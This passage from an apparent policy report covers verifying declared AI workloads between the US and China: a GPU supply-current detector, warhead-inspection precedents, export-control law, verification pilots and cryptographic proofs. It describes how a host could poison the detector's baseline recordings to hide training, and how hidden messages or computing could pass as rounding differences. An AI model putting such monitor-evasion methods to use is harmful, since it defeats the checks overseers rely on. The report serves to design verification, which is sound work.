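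An experiment with a different kind of check shows how a known-answer test can mislead. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of an H200 to see whether the chip was doing only its declared work. Trained only on recordings of permitted work, the detector found all 188 periods of training hidden in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A similar probe could monitor sealed servers between replays, but this test used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights.

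The recordings came from the monitored chip itself, so a host could corrupt them. Kimpson simulated this by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all hidden training that ran in the time a permitted job left free. It still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with ordinary training would have concluded that it worked.

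For replay, test jobs should closely resemble the developer's real work, and their expected answers should come from chips outside the host's control. American inspectors have plenty of Nvidia chips for this. For Huawei hardware, they would need at least a few independently obtained Ascend chips, but a few would be much easier to get than several hundred.

### The warhead precedent

Kimpson compares the recording problem to one in nuclear arms control. Inspectors can check a warhead by comparing its radiation with a template, a measurement taken from a warhead they believe to be genuine. The hard part is showing that the warhead used for the template is genuine.

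Researchers studying warhead inspections also had to plan for measuring equipment that the host controls, because a host will not let a device leave once it has measured a secret object. A common proposal is for the host to supply several identical devices. The inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take away and dismantle. The devices show only a simple result, such as a red or green light. The procedure above applies the same idea by setting aside two servers for dismantling.

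Using chips the inspected state already owns works best for simple electronics. According to *A system overview*, three decades of research have produced no device that nuclear rivals could both trust, except for extremely simple chips. AI accelerators are far more complex, so dismantling one might not reveal a small change.

### Where export law returns

Using the host's machines avoids shipping accelerators, but some US rules still apply. An American team would need BIS's permission under General Prohibition 10 to replay a run on Ascend chips. It would also need permission to use smuggled Nvidia chips if it knew how they had reached China.

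Even legally purchased Nvidia chips could raise export-control problems. If a Chinese developer lent its H200s to inspectors, BIS might treat the loan as a transfer to a new user within China, which it normally refuses. The developer could argue that it was still the user, since its own staff would run the servers while the inspectors watched. The treaty parties should get BIS to confirm before the first inspection that the developer would still count as the user.

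American inspectors could take chips home for examination more easily than Chinese inspectors could. If American inspectors took an Nvidia chip from Shanghai to a laboratory in the United States, the shipment would probably not need a BIS license, because the EAR control goods going abroad. Sending the chip back to Shanghai would need one. Chinese inspectors who took an Nvidia chip home from a data center in Texas would be exporting it to China. BIS would normally refuse a license for a Blackwell chip, so they might have to examine it in the United States with their own instruments.

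BIS's allowance for technical analysis fits dismantling an Ascend chip much better than using one for replay, but the inspectors should ask whether it also covers searching the chip for tampering. China might also require an export license.

Removing the two servers before anyone loads the developer's weights would make all of this easier for the host to accept.

| Inspection | What the host could most easily rig | Source of independent test answers | Main legal problem |
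|---|---|---|---|
| American team, Nvidia chips in China | Servers, software and added components | Nvidia chips in the United States | Possible transfer within China; General Prohibition 10 if the chips are smuggled |
| American team, Ascend chips in China | Everything, including the chip design if Huawei cooperates | A few Ascend chips, with BIS's permission | General Prohibition 10 |
| Chinese team, Nvidia chips in the United States | Everything, including the chip design if Nvidia cooperates | China's own Nvidia chips, but not legally for the newest models | License to take a chip to China |

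The maker of the chip therefore matters as much as its owner. A Chinese company would find it hard to alter the circuits of an Nvidia chip it had bought, so American inspectors could concentrate on the rest of the server. They could not assume the same of Ascend chips, nor could Chinese inspectors assume it of the chips in an American data center.

### What the pilots have tested

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm Amodo says it is creating a pilot for recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps, which copy the data traveling between machines, with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' check on a model's output tokens. Amodo's description gives no results. DiFR applies to inference, so the pilot as described would not show whether inspectors could replay training.

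Work on security is further behind than work on the algorithms. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a progress review by Amodo that rates four areas "not on track": the security of recomputation servers, the reporting of results, assurance that network taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. These areas matter most when the host owns the machines. No red team (a group hired to attack the system) had begun work on recomputation.

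Lucid, a startup, runs a separate testbed with H100 servers. According to Amodo, a government-funded red team controls the test plan there and publishes failures as well as successes. The red team's tests could show how a dishonest host might cheat, which an ordinary pilot cannot show when its operator has no reason to cheat.

Both projects use Nvidia chips from the same generation. Even if the projects succeed, someone would still have to find out whether repeated training runs on Ascend chips match exactly, how long an Ascend server takes to wipe, and whether its firmware could hide memory from inspectors. A single rack also cannot reproduce the traffic of a training run spread across hundreds of racks.

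Researchers who have studied the whole problem expect this to take years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware-based methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

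### Reducing the need for matching chips

Three other approaches would make inspectors less dependent on any particular chip, but each has drawbacks. Inspectors could accept results that match within a tolerance, but Cankaya warns that a developer could then hide messages or extra computing in differences that pass as rounding errors. Standardized arithmetic would make chips add numbers in a fixed order, which would slow them somewhat. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) imposed such an order through a compiler and brought 19 of 27 routines on two generations of Nvidia chips within 10 percent of their unrestricted speed. Developers would have to adopt the standard before training, and Chinese chipmakers would have to support it too. Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it had followed the declared procedure without revealing its data or lending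 its machines, but they have required a prohibitive amount of computing, by one estimate about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose checking random samples instead, which they estimate would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. They think a working prototype would take about three years, and their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of today's largest systems.
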